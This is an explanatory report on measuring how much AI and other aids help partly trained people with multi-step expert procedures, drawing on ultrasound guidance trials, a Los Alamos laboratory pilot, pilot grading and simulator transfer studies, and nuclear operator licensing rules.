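# Measuring How Much AI Assistance Helps Partly Trained People Carry Out Multi-Step Expert Procedures

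## What uplift, stages and ceilings mean

Uplift is the change in performance that a tool causes, or how well people do with it minus how well similar people do without it. The tool may be a cockpit instrument, software that guides an ultrasound probe, or a language model that answers questions in text. Researchers usually estimate uplift with a randomized controlled trial, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without the tool and compare the results. Uplift is harder to measure when the task is a long procedure that experts take years to learn. The tool can help with one part and hinder another, and a single verdict at the end combines both effects.

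A harmless example is the limited echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart that covers only a few standard views. For each view, the operator holds a probe to the patient's chest, tilts it until the right image appears and saves a short clip. A cardiologist reads the clips later. Some newer devices analyse the live image and display directions for moving the probe. In *Artificial intelligence in breaking the learning curve for echocardiography* (2026), nine novices had eight hours of standardized training and then scanned 159 patients with a handheld device of this kind. The operator in our example is a nurse who has had one such day of training.

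A stage is a part of the procedure with its own observable pass criterion or score. Each view the nurse has to record is a stage, and the criterion could be that a cardiologist who doesn't know who held the probe judges the clip usable. The endpoint is the single result researchers use to judge the whole procedure or the whole trial, such as whether the full set of clips lets the cardiologist say if the heart pumps normally. The procedure may also contain a critical step, which means that anyone who fails that step fails the whole procedure, regardless of their other scores. For example, a nurse who saves good clips under the wrong patient's name still fails.

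Two success rates describe a stage. The conditional success rate is the share of those who reach the stage who pass it. The cumulative success rate is the share of everyone who started who has passed it. A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States has figures for both. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to attempt a common three-day procedure. Five had the internet only, and five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, a language model from OpenAI. On the first attempt the counts were these:

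| Stage | Internet only: passed, of those who reached it | With the model: passed, of those who reached it | Cumulative success, internet only | Cumulative success, with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day one | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 80% | 100% |
| Day two | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 20% | 60% |
| Day three | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 20% | 60% |

When only people who pass one stage can attempt the next, the cumulative rate is the product of the conditional rates. For the internet group, this is 4/5 × 1/4 × 1/1 = 1/5. The conditional rates show that most of the failures happened on day two. They need careful interpretation, because only one person in the internet group reached day three, after the other four had failed earlier stages. By then, random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups are alike.

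The sample is far too small to establish uplift. Four of the ten people finished on the first attempt, and if the model had made no difference, three or more of those four would have been in the model group by chance about 26% of the time. The result also depends on the endpoint. After a second attempt, four of five people in the model group and three of five in the other group had finished, so the difference fell from 40 percentage points to 20. Specialists also helped people who got stuck, so neither total measures what participants could do alone.

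In the heart scan, by contrast, a nurse who misses one view can still try the next, so everyone attempts every stage and the two rates are the same. Researchers then can't work out the endpoint by multiplying the stage rates, and have to count complete sets person by person. Suppose that nurses pass each of ten views 90% of the time. If failures are independent, about 35% of nurses record a complete set (0.9¹⁰). If the same tenth of the nurses fail every view, 90% record one.

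### Three comparisons

Measuring uplift in the strict sense means comparing assisted users with unassisted ones. In *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning*, Kumar, Baum and colleagues (2025) lent personal ultrasound devices to 38 hospital doctors without sonography training for two weeks. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received devices with software guidance. All the doctors then scanned the same standardized patient. According to the trial's preprint, *Limited Echocardiogram Acquisition by Clinicians Aided with Deep Learning*, the five-view scan took 152 seconds with guidance and 266 without, and image quality scores were 15 with guidance and 11 without. This is good evidence that the guidance helped, but the comparison does not show how close the guided doctors came to a sonographer's performance.

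To learn that, researchers need an expert benchmark, meaning the scores of qualified people on the same stages under the same conditions. *A machine learning algorithm supports ultrasound-naïve novices* describes 19 first-semester medical students who used guidance software and took 2.5 to 4 minutes per clip, significantly longer than an expert. One expert is a weak benchmark because another might have been quicker or slower. Comparing novices with experts also doesn't show how much the software helped. Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, tested nurses without ultrasound experience on ten views in a nonrandomized noninferiority study (a design for showing that performance falls short of a standard by no more than a chosen margin). Guided nurses may meet such a standard, but without a randomized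 group of unguided nurses, researchers can't tell how much of the result is due to the software.

The remaining comparison is between assisted users and the tool alone. It is impossible in the heart scan example, because the software cannot hold the probe, but it is easy with language models, because researchers can give the model the test questions directly. Developers publish many scores for models working alone, on tests called benchmarks (unrelated to the expert benchmark). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a high benchmark score does not imply that a model's users will do better at real tasks. If a model alone answers 90% of the questions correctly and people working with it answer 60%, they are not making full use of what the model can do. If the figures are reversed, people are correcting the model's mistakes. Neither result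 estimates uplift, because nobody in the comparison worked without the tool.

### What different organisations mean by "uplift"

AI laboratories and institutes use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* compares several usages. RAND, an American policy research organisation, counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tied the term to how bad actors might use AI to cause real-world harm. Anthropic's usage has a similar focus but doesn't specify how to measure uplift. OpenAI seldom uses the word, but has applied it to improvements from one model version to the next, without human subjects. The paper avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presupposes improvement, and prefers the neutral "treatment effect". The objection is fair,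 since a tool that distracts or misleads people has negative uplift, and a trial has to be able to detect that.

Romero-Severson and colleagues move further away from defining uplift as a difference. They say "real uplift" occurs when an AI system enables an untrained person to perform a complex task competently, though they concede that the notion of uplift is "not well defined". If competence begins at an 80% pass rate, a nurse who improves from 78% to 81% has had real uplift, but one who improves from 20% to 70% has not. Such a threshold is useful for judging whether a person can now do the job, but it doesn't show how much the tool contributed.

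OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, relative to unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Trials rarely use that baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, explains that researchers often give the control group internet access without AI tools, but search engines now include AI in their results, and participants may use a commercial model after hours. A control group that gets AI help in these ways is likely to do better than people with only the 2021 tools would, so the trial will tend to find a smaller difference than the one OpenAI's threshold refers to.

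An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set the corresponding threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. These threshold definitions don't quantify "meaningful" or "significantly". Both texts also change over time. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists version 3.0 in February 2026 and version 3.1 in April, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework.

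### Performance with the tool and skill without it

A person who performs well with a tool may not have learned anything. Suppose a nurse practises with guidance for two weeks and then scans faster with the guidance on. The software may be directing each movement of the probe, or the nurse may have learned the movements and could now manage without it. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by testing the same people again with the guidance off and comparing them with a group that practised for as long without it.

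A hospital that keeps the software running may care only about assisted performance, while a hospital whose devices sometimes fail needs to know how well its staff perform without the software. Relying on a tool can also weaken people's skills. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists skill atrophy among the harms that researchers should look for, and notes that some harms may emerge only after long use or once the tool is gone.

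Uplift can also mean either the effect of being offered a tool or the effect of using it. In the trial by Kumar and colleagues, the doctors chose how much to use their devices. Comparing everyone offered guidance with everyone not offered it gives the intention-to-treat effect, which includes people who barely used the guidance. The effect among those who used it may be larger, and researchers should report it separately.

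### Ceilings and floors

A tool can seem to do nothing at a stage, or to stop helping at a certain point, for several possible reasons. The right response depends on which one applies. The numbers in the next three paragraphs are invented.

A measurement ceiling exists when scores are so close to the top of the scale that they can't show improvement. Suppose 95% of unassisted nurses and 97% of assisted nurses record a usable clip of the easiest view. The software may have made the clips much sharper, but grading them only as "usable" or "not usable" would not capture the difference. Researchers can address this by grading the clips more finely, recording the time taken, or choosing patients who are harder to scan. Time is a good candidate because two people can both produce a usable clip even if one takes four times as long.

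A tool ceiling is the level at which assisted performance stops improving, which may be below the expert level. On a harder ultrasound view, nurses pass 40% of the time without assistance and 70% with it, and further practice does not raise the assisted rate. Sonographers pass 90% of the time on the same patients. Perhaps the software directs the probe well but gives no help with positioning the patient. A finer scale would measure the plateau more exactly but not raise it. Raising it requires improving the software or teaching the nurses what it leaves out.

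At a floor, success is so rare in every group that researchers cannot detect a real difference. For example, if nurses with a day's training had five minutes to complete a ten-view scan, perhaps one in fifty would succeed unaided and two in fifty with the software's guidance. Researchers couldn't tell from these results whether the software had doubled the success rate or had no effect. To make a difference easier to detect, they can allow more time, recruit far more people, or score each view separately so that partial progress counts.

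Expert scores help tell the two ceilings apart. If sonographers score clearly higher than assisted nurses on the same scale, the scale could have recorded better performance, so the limit comes from the tool or its users. If the sonographers also cluster at the top, the nurses may have caught up, or the scale may not extend high enough to show a remaining gap. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires a finer measure and careful statistical analysis.

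Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend procedures that few or none of the control group can finish, because a task that most people complete unaided cannot show uplift. This avoids a measurement ceiling but can create a floor, since a procedure hard enough to stop every control may stop the assisted group too. They also recommend dividing the procedure into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, which makes a hard task usable.

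### The gap share

The gap share puts the three scores together. It is the fraction of the distance between unassisted and expert performance that assistance closes:

gap share = (assisted − unassisted) / (expert − unassisted)

For the harder view above, the gap share is (70 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 30/50, or 60%. A gap share of zero means the tool made no difference, and 100% means assisted users matched the experts. It is above 100% if they did better than the experts, and below zero if the tool made them worse.

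The formula also works for times, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign. The doctors in the trial by Kumar and colleagues needed 266 seconds without guidance and 152 with it. If a sonographer took 100 seconds on the same patient, the gap share would be 114/166, or 69%. If the sonographer took 140 seconds, it would be 114/126, or 90%. The doctors' performance is the same in both cases, so a gap share can be no more reliable than its expert benchmark.

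The gap share, meaning the fraction of the gap between unassisted users and experts that assistance closes, becomes useless when the two groups score nearly the same. If experts pass the easiest view 98% of the time and unassisted users pass it 95% of the time, one percentage point of uplift closes a third of the gap, and a few lucky scans can produce that. Any report of a gap share should include the unassisted, assisted and expert scores.

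### Why partly trained users are a distinct case

A partly trained user, such as the nurse with a day's ultrasound training, has some relevant training but cannot yet do the whole procedure to expert standard. Much of the policy debate concerns people like this, even where the documents call them novices. OpenAI defines its "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic's earlier wording gave undergraduate science and engineering degrees as an example. The Los Alamos volunteers had never worked at a laboratory bench, so their results may not apply to partly trained users, or vice versa.

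Partly trained users may pass the easy early stages of a procedure without help. Their scores on those stages are then already near the ceiling, so a tool has room to improve only the later ones, and an average across all stages understates its effect there. Suppose nurses working unaided pass three of five stages 95% of the time and the other two 40% of the time. A tool that raises the pass rate on the two hard stages to 70% adds 30 points on each, but it raises the average by only 12 points, from 73% to 85%. Complete beginners might improve at every stage, or fail so early that they never reach the later ones.

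*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists expertise in the field and familiarity with AI as the strongest expected influences on how much a tool helps, and recommends measuring both before assigning participants to groups. As a rule of thumb, the paper says that showing the effect differs between levels of training takes about four times as many participants as showing an overall effect.

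Partly trained people may also be better than beginners at judging a tool's advice. In early sessions at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and audio repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A beginner can notice that a button is missing, but some experience might help a user catch a less obvious error, such as a wrong dial setting.

This hypothesis could be false. People with a little training may be overconfident and reject good advice because it conflicts with something they half remember. One could test this directly by giving people at several levels of training the same mixture of sound and faulty advice on a harmless task, then counting how often each group follows the faulty advice and how often it rejects the sound advice.

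## How pilots are graded, and how aviation measures the value of an aid

For decades, aviation authorities have scored long procedures in parts. A flight has stages (takeoff, climb, cruise, descent and landing), and someone who handles one well may handle another badly. Examiners use stage scores to decide who may fly. Researchers have used similar scores to measure how much a simulator or a cockpit display helps people who aren't yet expert pilots.

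### From tolerance to pass or fail

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes the standards for each pilot certificate. The FAA's *Private Pilot for Airplane Category Airman Certification Standards* lists elements of knowledge, risk management and flight proficiency for each flying task. For the steep turn, a full circle with the wings banked at about 45 degrees, the applicant must understand the aerodynamics and manage risks such as collision and distraction. CFI Notebook's *Steep Turns Lesson Plan*, a guide for flight instructors, reproduces the numerical tolerances. The applicant must stay within 100 feet of the starting altitude, 10 knots of the starting airspeed and 5 degrees of the intended bank, then roll out within 10 degrees of the original heading.

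Suppose one pilot strays 20 feet from the starting altitude, a second 95 feet and a third 110 feet, and all three meet the other tolerances. On a strict reading, the first two pass and the third fails, although the second pilot's error is much closer to the third's than to the first's. An aid that cut a pilot's error from 95 feet to 20, or from 300 feet to 110, would leave the pass rate unchanged.

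Airlines can keep more of this information. The FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017) is guidance for a voluntary scheme in which airlines replace fixed training hours with tests of proficiency. An airline in the scheme divides a pilot's job into phases of flight, then tasks such as a normal takeoff, then subtasks such as lifting off, and if necessary single actions such as raising the nose to a target angle. For each task and subtask, it writes a proficiency objective stating what the pilot must do, under what conditions and within what limits.

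Instructors then grade each item on a scale. In the FAA's example, a 5 means performance stayed well within the standard. A 4 means there were minor deviations that the pilot noticed and corrected promptly, and a 3 means there were deviations that the pilot noticed and mostly corrected. A 2 means the pilot missed or failed to correct the deviations, but the flight remained safe. A 1 means there were major uncorrected deviations that could destroy the aircraft or kill someone.

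On this scale, a pilot who drifts 110 feet in the steep turn but notices and quickly climbs back might get a 4, while one who drifts just as far and never notices might get a 2. Under pass/fail grading, both would simply fail. The difference matters in studies of an aid because a display could make pilots more precise without making them better at catching their own mistakes.

The FAA requires airlines to grade individual items more finely than pass or fail, but the overall result is still pass or fail. Each airline has to define in advance what counts as failure. (Medical educators have developed formal methods for choosing a pass mark.) The overall result determines whether the pilot can go back to work, and the item grades help the airline see what to teach.

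According to the FAA, most accidents come from a chain of errors that builds up during a flight. A test that restarts for each manoeuvre prevents such a chain from forming, so the scheme uses simulated flights of six or eight linked segments, called event sets, which usually follow the phases of flight. An instructor can grade each segment while the crew deals with the consequences of earlier mistakes. This makes the grades more realistic but harder to interpret, because a poor landing may come from poor landing skills or from a badly planned descent ten minutes earlier. Researchers can separate the two by running some sessions straight through and starting others at the landing.

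The FAA also labels a task "critical" if performing it poorly would have a large effect on safety. The label determines how often airlines test the task. Airlines test critical tasks that pilots rarely practise in normal work, such as handling an engine failure on takeoff, in every evaluation period, typically 12 months. A critical task differs from a critical step, where one failure fails the whole test. Critical steps are more familiar from the licensing of nuclear operators, but the Civil Air Patrol, the volunteer auxiliary of the US Air Force, has a similar rule. Its evaluators normally grade each task as qualified, qualified with more training warranted, or unsatisfactory. If the pilot damages the aircraft, they must record the whole event as a failure.

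The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, takes a different approach called evidence-based training. Instructors assess competencies that pilots need throughout a flight, such as manual flying, communication and workload management. This is a form of competency-based training. Halldale's *Clearing the Confusion About AQP, CBTA, & EBT* describes competency-based training as a broad concept that has spread through many industries under several names. A low score for communication, which may combine evidence from the takeoff, descent and landing, suggests why a pilot is struggling, while a low score for the descent shows which part of the flight is causing trouble. An aid could improve one competency in every phase or every competency in one phase, so researchers learn more if they record scores by both competency and phase.

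### Whether instructors agree

A five-point scale is useful only if different instructors would give the same performance similar grades. Rater calibration is training that makes instructors' grades more consistent. Typically, instructors watch the same recorded flights, grade them independently, and then compare their grades with one another's and with a reference grade agreed on by experts. Both comparisons are necessary because instructors can agree with one another and still all be too lenient.

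The simplest measure is the percentage of grades on which two people agree, but this can be high by chance when nearly everyone passes. If two instructors each passed 90 of the same 100 manoeuvres at random, they would still agree on 82% of them on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two instructors actually agree on 86%, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only 0.22.

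Calibration training doesn't always work. In one test, ten check instructors at a pilot school graded flights before and after the training. The researcher expected every measure of agreement and accuracy to improve, but the results were mixed. The test also had no comparison group, so even a clear improvement might have come from practice with the grading task.

A scale that relies less on judgement may do better. *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer* (Povenmire and Roscoe, 1972) used one that covered ten manoeuvres. For each manoeuvre, observers marked the pilot's largest deviation on four to six quantities, such as altitude or airspeed. Earlier studies had found a reliability between observers above 0.80, where 1 is perfect. That is good, but reliability coefficients often measure whether observers rank pilots in the same order, so they can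 be high even when one observer is consistently harsher than another. This would exaggerate the aid's benefit if the harsher observer graded most of the unassisted group.

### Flight hours saved per simulator hour

A flight simulator is an aid that students leave behind when they take off, so its value depends on what they learn from it. The transfer effectiveness ratio measures this in hours. If students with no simulator time need an average of Y₀ flight hours to pass, and students with x simulator hours need Yₓ, then:

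transfer effectiveness ratio = (Y₀ − Yₓ) / x

A ratio of 1 means that each simulator hour saves one flight hour, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it saves half a flight hour. The ratio is negative if students pick up habits in the simulator that they later have to unlearn.

This is an average over all the simulator time, but the first hour may save much more than the tenth. To isolate the effect of the later hours, researchers compare two groups that both used the simulator. If one group had *a* hours and the other had *b*, the incremental ratio is (Yₐ − Y_b) / (b − a).

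Povenmire and Roscoe measured both ratios at the University of Illinois in the autumn of 1971. They randomly assigned students with no flying experience to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a ground trainer, the Link GAT-1, alongside lessons in a light aircraft. The results were as follows:

| Trainer hours | Passed, of those who completed flight training | Average flight hours to pass | Flight hours saved | Average ratio | Incremental ratio |
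|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 of 20 | 45.42 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 13 of 14 | 40.26 | 5.16 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 9 of 14 | 38.62 | 6.80 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 10 of 17 | 37.93 | 7.49 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The first three trainer hours saved 5.16 flight hours, or 1.72 each. The next four saved only 1.64 hours (40.26 − 38.62), or 0.41 each, and the last four saved 0.17 each. The average ratio understates this decline. At seven hours it was still 0.97, which suggests the trainer was replacing flight time almost hour for hour, but by then each additional hour was saving less than half an hour in the air.

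The incremental ratio also shows when to stop using the trainer. An hour in the trainer cost $16 including the instructor, and an hour in the aircraft cost $22. Another trainer hour was therefore worth buying only if it saved at least 16/22, or 0.73, of a flight hour. Povenmire and Roscoe estimated that the savings fell below this level between the fourth and fifth trainer hours.

The pattern of diminishing returns is believable, but the exact ratios are less certain. The flight times include only students who passed, and the pass rate was 93% in the three-hour group and 59% in the 11-hour group. If the 11-hour group lost more of its slow learners, its average flight time would be lower even if the extra trainer time had taught the remaining students nothing. The report gives a probability of almost 50% that such uneven pass rates would arise by chance. A standard chi-square test on the counts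 in the table gives about 19%. With so few students, neither figure rules out a real difference.

The course rules may also have affected the result. They capped flight and trainer time at 50 hours combined, which should have left students with 11 trainer hours only 39 hours for flying. That cap alone could have lowered their average flying time, though instructors evidently applied it loosely, since four of the ten successful students in that group flew more than 39 hours.

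Povenmire and Roscoe used a second measure that depended less on the timetable. They fitted a straight line to each student's scores on successive flight checks and calculated when the line reached the passing standard. The savings were similar, at 4.59, 6.22 and 7.19 hours. However, students varied so much on this measure that chance would produce differences this large about 29% of the time, compared with 0.14% for the dates of the actual tests.

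The same trainer had apparently done better in 1969, when 11 hours in it saved 11.0 flight hours instead of 7.2. Chance could explain the difference, but Povenmire and Roscoe also suspected that the trainers had become less effective because they often broke down and the instructors had lost enthusiasm for them. If so, the ratio depends on the people using the trainer as well as on the trainer itself, and a measurement from one school may not hold at another. Rantanen and Talleur, in *Incremental transfer and cost effectiveness of groundbased flight trainers*, reviewed 19 transfer studies spanning 56 years and found it hard to draw clear conclusions about how best to use the devices.

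### Pathway displays and simplified controls

Pilots have a cockpit display on throughout the flight, so experiments with displays usually measure how pilots perform while using them. Flying in cloud is a demanding test for private pilots without an instrument rating, because they fly mainly by looking outside. Flying magazine describes a 1954 University of Illinois study in which such pilots lost control after an average of 178 seconds in simulated cloud. After three to four hours of training in a simple technique using basic instruments, they succeeded in 59 of 60 trials. The value of a display that only keeps these pilots in control should therefore be judged against half a day of training.

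A pathway display, or "highway in the sky", shows the intended route as a series of frames for the pilot to fly through. Some versions draw the terrain ahead from a database, a feature called synthetic vision. In *Initial development of a metric to describe the level of safety*, Bartolone, Glaab and colleagues tested such displays in a NASA simulator with 25 pilots. Eight had no instrument rating and averaged 178 hours of experience. The other 17 were instrument-rated, with eight averaging 465 hours and nine averaging 5,444. Before the test, each pilot had about two hours of briefing and two hours in the simulator with an instructor.

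The pilots flew with conventional dials and with three newer displays, in random order. One of the newer displays had a flight director, which is a marker showing which way to steer. Another had a pathway, and the third had a pathway and terrain. All three came with a moving map. The main score was the percentage of time a pilot stayed within set limits, and the results depended on the type of approach:

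- In clear weather, pilots flying a rectangular pattern around the airport stayed within the limits about 98% of the time, with no significant difference between experience levels. The limits were wide, at half a nautical mile to either side and 250 feet up or down for most of the pattern. The scores had almost reached the measurement ceiling.
- On an instrument approach in cloud, where radio beams guide the pilot to the runway, the average across all pilots was 74% with dials and between 88% and 93% with the newer displays. Four of the eight low-time pilots could not complete the approach with dials. Three became disoriented, and the fourth crashed into terrain. All eight completed it with each of the newer displays.
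- When the pilots flew the rectangular pattern in cloud, they averaged 82% with the newer displays, and experience again made no significant difference. Nobody flew this approach with dials, because the researchers considered them unsuitable for it, so the experiment gives no estimate of uplift here.

The instrument approach is the best evidence that a display helped low-time pilots, but the display did not bring them fully up to the level of the other pilots. The published averages imply that, even if every instrument-rated pilot had scored 100% with dials, the low-time pilots could have averaged at most 87% with the newer displays, while the other pilots averaged at least 91%.

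Bartolone and colleagues also combined the flying score with the pilots' own ratings of workload, awareness and readability. On this combined score, low-time pilots with the pathway and terrain were not significantly different from the 465-hour group with dials. That is encouraging if the question is whether a new display makes low-time pilots as safe as today's instrument pilots. It is weaker evidence that the two groups were equal, since groups of eight can differ without the difference reaching significance, and half of the score came from the pilots' opinions. The comparison also had the experts using older equipment, and when instrument-rated pilots had the new displays too, they still did better on the flying score.

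The pathway itself may have contributed little to the gain. Pilots scored 90% with the flight director, 93% with the pathway and 88% with the pathway and terrain, and these differences were not significant. Showing terrain did not make pilots fly more accurately, but they reported greater awareness of their surroundings. It could help in situations that this approach didn't test.

In *Interaction Between Various Terrain Portrayals and Guidance/Tunnel Symbology Concepts*, Takallu, Wong and colleagues had 18 pilots fly a simulated route through Alaska's Merrill Pass in cloud, 500 feet above the ground. Six had no instrument rating, six were instrument-rated with moderate experience, and six were professionals with thousands of hours. The pilots without an instrument rating flew as accurately as the moderately experienced ones. The professionals did somewhat worse than both groups with four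 of the six guidance formats.

Takallu and colleagues suggested that age and the small screens lowered the professionals' performance. The professionals were 56 years old on average, and they may also have had more old habits to set aside. Their results therefore don't show that experience itself harms performance. An expert benchmark requires the same conditions for everyone, but experts may not perform their best on a display that is new to them. Testing the professionals on their usual instruments as well would show whether the low-time pilots had reached expert performance or the professionals had fallen below it.

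The design of the pathway made a large difference. Formats with a marker for the pilot to follow cut sideways error by about half compared with the flight director. A tunnel with only corner marks did not reduce sideways error compared with the flight director, and it increased vertical error.

Simplifying the controls can lower the experience requirement further. In an ordinary aircraft, moving one control changes several things, and students spend much of their training learning to compensate. Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center built a simulator in which the throttle set only the speed, pushing or pulling the wheel set only the rate of climb or descent, and turning it set only the rate of turn. The software also prevented stalls. They combined these controls with a pathway display and recruited 18 people, 13 of whom had never flown.

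After a briefing of about 30 minutes and no practice, all the participants completed a ten-minute circuit from takeoff to landing, most of it in simulated cloud. A few non-pilots lost the pathway in the first turn and had to follow arrows back to it. The engineers concluded that novices needed both the display and the simplified controls. Because everyone finished, the completion rate doesn't distinguish the novices from the pilots in the group, two of whom were research pilots with more than 6,000 hours. The task also left out much of a pilot's job, such as planning the route and dealing with equipment failures.

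Aviation Today's *Synthetic Vision* (2018) reports that 24 junior Avianca pilots used a synthetic vision display after volcanic ash had stopped both engines of a simulated Boeing 787. They had no previous experience with the equipment and managed what the magazine calls a "near safe landing". That result alone doesn't show how much the display helped.

All these results describe pilots whose displays were working. The closest evidence on what happens when an aid stops being useful is an experiment in which eight helicopter pilots used three navigation displays: one that suggested a single route, one that showed the range of possible routes, and a basic display. In unusual situations, the pilots made the best decision 6 times out of 16 with the suggested route and 14 times out of 16 with each of the other two displays. They still preferred the display that suggested a route.

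A complete display failure in cloud could be worse. A private pilot who had learned to fly through cloud only by following a pathway on the screen might be little better prepared to fly without it than the pilots who lost control after 178 seconds in 1954. A simulator experiment could test this by switching the display off without warning during the approach.

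## How nuclear control-room operators are scored step by step

In the United States, anyone who operates the controls of a commercial nuclear reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A reactor operator works the controls, and a senior reactor operator also directs others. Applicants take a written examination and an operating test. The operating test has a walkthrough part, in which they carry out short tasks alone, and a simulator part, in which they work as a crew through a series of equipment failures.

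The rules are in the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, usually called NUREG-1021. The current version, Revision 12, took effect in March 2022, according to the NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024).

### Grading a single task

The tasks in the walkthrough are called job performance measures. Each has starting conditions, a cue to begin, and a task standard that describes the required end state. The test writer sets a performance standard for every step and marks the critical steps, which the applicant must perform correctly, in the right order and at the right time, to reach the end state.

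In one invented task, the applicant switches the flow of cooling water from pump A to pump B, which takes experienced staff about ten minutes.

| Step | Performance standard | Critical? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the oil level in pump B | No |
| 2 | Open the inlet valve of pump B | Yes |
| 3 | Start pump B | Yes |
| 4 | Set the flow between 4,950 and 5,050 gallons per minute | Yes |
| 5 | Stop pump A | Yes |
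| 6 | Record the change in the log | No |

One applicant skips the oil level and forgets the log but gets the other four steps right. The grade is satisfactory, though the examiner writes down both omissions. A second applicant sets the flow at 4,800, notices the gauge and raises the flow to 5,000 before stopping pump A. This is also satisfactory, provided that the low flow did not degrade the system. A third leaves the flow at 4,800 and reports that the task is complete. The grade is unsatisfactory, even though this applicant got five of the six steps right, one more than the first.

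When an applicant's performance raises doubts, the examiner asks follow-up questions. If an answer reveals a severe gap in knowledge, the examiner can give an unsatisfactory grade even if the applicant reached the end state.

A tool that warned applicants whenever the flow was outside the limits might prompt the applicant who stopped at 4,800 to correct it, which would improve the grade. If the tool instead helped the self-correcting applicant set the flow properly at the first attempt, the grade would not reflect the benefit, because it would be satisfactory either way. To detect both effects, researchers have to record the first attempt, any correction and the final state separately.

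The NRC also screens out tasks that are too easy or too hard to be informative. Reviewers rate difficulty from 1 to 5 and reject tasks at either extreme. A task with fewer than two critical steps, or one that only requires looking up an answer, probably rates a 1. A task with more than 30 steps, or one that takes over 45 minutes, probably rates a 5. These limits reduce the risk of ceiling and floor effects, but they suit applicants who have finished a plant's training course. Someone with a week's training could score at the floor on a task that is moderately difficult for those applicants.

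When Revision 12 was a draft, Comanche Peak, a nuclear plant in Texas, objected to the rule requiring two critical steps. It pointed out that some important tasks have only one, such as stopping the reactor coolant pumps after a small leak when conditions require it. The NRC kept the rule. Researchers who adopt it should check that they aren't leaving out short tasks where a single error matters most.

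In some tasks, called "alternate path" tasks, equipment fails or responds unexpectedly, and the applicant has to recognise the problem and find another approved way to finish. Four to six of the 11 plant-system tasks that a reactor operator performs must be of this kind. In the invented example, pump B might stop a minute after starting. A tool that displays the next line of the procedure could help with the ordinary version but not with this one, so researchers should report results for the two versions separately.

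### From 15 tasks to a walkthrough result

A reactor operator applicant performs four administrative tasks, such as checking a maintenance record, and the 11 plant-system tasks. To pass the walkthrough, the applicant must earn satisfactory grades on at least 80% of the tasks (12 of 15), including at least two of the four administrative tasks. Someone who passes all 11 system tasks but only one administrative task therefore fails, despite reaching 12 of 15.

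An applicant who misses a critical step therefore fails that task but may still get the licence, because missing one in each of three tasks still allows a pass on the walkthrough. As with the tolerances for a steep turn, some improvements, such as a rise from 12 satisfactory tasks to 15, don't change the result.

### Critical tasks in the simulator

In the simulator, up to three applicants form a crew and respond to a scenario that usually lasts 60 to 90 minutes. Examiners grade each applicant individually. Before the test, the scenario's writers choose critical tasks, which are actions that matter to the safety of the plant or the public. Each task must be achievable and have a cue to act, a measurable standard and feedback on whether the action worked.

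The standard has to include a limit beyond which the crew has failed. The NRC gives the example of an instruction to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. This is not objective enough, because an operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still have met it. "Understands the alarm" also can't be the standard for a critical task, because an examiner can observe only what the applicant does or says.

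Examiners can add a critical task to the scoring after the scenario if an applicant endangers the plant in a way nobody had planned for. Researchers testing an AI tool need a similar rule, because a score sheet that lists only the expected steps could leave out an unnecessary and harmful action that the tool suggested.

The simulator grade combines critical tasks with competencies. For reactor operators, the competencies are diagnosing conditions, using procedures, operating controls and communicating. Each has three parts, called rating factors, which start at 3 points. In all competencies except communication, which has more lenient rules, an ordinary deficiency costs one point. A significant deficiency, such as causing an unplanned power change of more than 10%, costs two, and failing a critical task costs three. The examiner multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. For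 example, an applicant with one ordinary and one significant deficiency in operating the controls might have these scores:

| Rating factor | Weight | Score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and moving the controls | 0.34 | 2 | 0.68 |
| Understanding the system | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Taking manual control | 0.33 | 3 | 0.99 |
| Competency grade | | | 2.00 |

The applicant normally needs more than 1.8 in every competency, so this grade is high enough. One more ordinary deficiency, in taking manual control, would lower it to 1.67 and fail the applicant. (A communication grade between 1.0 and 1.8 is acceptable if all the others are at least 2.0.)

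An applicant who fails two critical tasks fails the simulator test, whatever their competency grades, but failing one is not necessarily enough to fail the test. For example, an applicant who scores 0 for taking manual control and 3 for the other two factors still gets 2.01 for the competency. Failing a critical task is therefore less decisive than failing a critical step in a job performance measure. Examiners can recommend failing someone for a single error with serious safety consequences, but they must justify this in writing and get NRC headquarters to agree.

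Early mistakes can change what happens later in a scenario, as they do in airline flight simulations. If a crew's actions make a planned critical task invalid, examiners can run another scenario so that the applicants still face all the required events.

### Help from others and the licence decision

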